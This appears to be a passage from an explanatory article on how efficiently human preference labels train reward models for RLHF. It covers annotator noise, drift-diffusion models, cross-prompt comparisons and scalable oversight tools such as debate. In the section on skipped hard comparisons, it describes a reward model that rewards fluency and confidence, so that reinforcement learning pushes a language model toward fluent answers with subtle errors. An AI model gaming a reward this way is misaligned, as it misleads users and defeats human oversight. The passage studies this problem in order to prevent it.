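A developer can also reduce the number of labels needed by choosing comparisons with wider gaps in quality. Two responses to the same prompt are often similar in quality, especially if the same language model wrote both. An annotator could instead compare responses to different prompts, such as an explanation of photosynthesis and a summary of a contract, and say which is the better response to its own prompt.

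If the variance in quality between prompts is three times the variance within them, the typical quality gap between two responses is twice as wide when they answer different prompts as when they answer the same one. By Xing's bound, comparisons across prompts then need a quarter as many labels at the same noise scale. But the annotator has to understand two tasks and weigh different kinds of merit against each other. If that doubles the noise scale, comparisons across prompts need as many labels as comparisons within a prompt.

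Comparisons between responses to different prompts could also help determine the separate factor for each prompt, which ordinary labels can't determine. Changing a prompt's factor changes the predicted results when its responses are compared with responses to other prompts. This works only if each response is as noisy in these mixed comparisons as in ordinary ones.

Training on such labels has another drawback, because a reward model could do well on them by learning which prompts tend to get poor answers. That wouldn't help it choose between two responses to the same prompt, which is what reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection require.

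### What gets lost when hard comparisons are skipped

Preferential Bayesian optimization needs to find only one good option. If a chemist ends up with a good molecule from a familiar family, it may not matter that she never learned much about other families. A reward model, however, has to score whatever a language model writes, including responses that annotators find hard to judge.

If annotators only compare responses whose errors are obvious, their labels train the reward model to penalize obvious errors, but its scores for subtle errors depend on how it generalizes. If it has learned to reward fluency and confidence, a fluent response with a subtle error may score highly. Reinforcement learning would then push the language model towards such responses, and a developer who kept skipping the hard pairs, where the errors are subtle, would get no labels that correct this.

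In the earlier table, a majority needs 11 voters to settle the easy comparison and about 170 to settle the hard one. By that measure, the hard comparison is worth asking about if its answer is at least 15 times as valuable. A false statement about a drug dose could easily matter that much more than a clumsy sentence. Information gain weights a bit about style the same as a bit about safety, unless the developer adds the value of each answer to the rule.

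Letting annotators answer "not sure" can create the same gap in the training data if developers discard those answers. Developers could instead keep them as a record of where annotators need help. They could also use a map of reliable examples to identify unfamiliar comparisons and send them to someone better qualified, instead of avoiding them.

### Making hard comparisons easier

The other approach is to raise the attention multiplier. Doubling it cuts the number of labels needed to about a quarter, so help that doubles it can save money even if each comparison takes three times as long. Proposals for "scalable oversight" aim to help people supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check. In debate, for example, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Xing argues that such proposals are useful to the extent that they raise the multiplier on the comparisons that matter.

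In the drift-diffusion model, taking more time and care corresponds to a wider boundary, while a tool that makes the difference between A and B easier to see speeds up the drift. In the table, "information" measures how well a label distinguishes a lead for A from an equal lead for B, and it is the quantity that Xing's bound is based on.

| Annotator | Drift | Boundary | Correct choices | Mean time | Information per unit of time |
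|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| More care | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 | 0.5 |
| Better tool | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 2 |

More care makes each label more accurate, but ignoring reading time, several quick comparisons would provide just as much information in the same time. The tool quadruples the information per unit of time. Careful comparisons are more efficient when reading time is included. If reading both responses adds 3 units to each comparison, one careful comparison takes about 6 units in total and provides as much information as 3.3 quick ones, which take about 13.

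Extra time makes annotators less accurate when the evidence they notice favors the worse response, as when they are impressed by a citation that doesn't support its claim. If the drift is −0.5, doubling the boundary lowers accuracy from 27% to 12%. These annotators need a tool that opens the cited source, or a colleague who knows the subject.

Choosing better judges could also greatly reduce the number of labels needed. The exact version of Xing's bound implies that, at a gap of one step, the least reliable participant in the tilted-bar experiment would need about 24 times as many labels as the most reliable one.

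The evidence favoring experts is encouraging but indirect. Daniels-Koch and Freedman's gains from choosing the best teacher came from simulations, and Zhao and colleagues compared researchers and general users who were judging different questions. Neither these results nor Xing's bounds show how much an annotator improves with more time, a tool or an AI assistant. Xing's paper lists interventions that demonstrably shift attention as a next step.

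*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also tries to change people's judgments instead of the model. In its experiments, people compared short clips of a delivery task, and the aim was to bring their choices closer to the formula the learning algorithm assumes. This could reduce errors caused by a wrong formula. But people can follow a formula consistently and still miss a false claim, so agreement with it doesn't measure accuracy.

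Annotators who work separately make some different mistakes, which partly cancel in a majority vote. If they all use the same AI assistant and it misses an error, they may all miss it too, and their agreement will make the label look more reliable than it is.

A direct test would use pairs of responses in which researchers have planted errors, so they know which response is better. They could give a random half of the annotators a tool, such as a citation checker, and compare how accurate each group is and how long it takes on errors of different sizes. They should include some pairs on which the tool gives wrong advice, to see how often annotators follow it.
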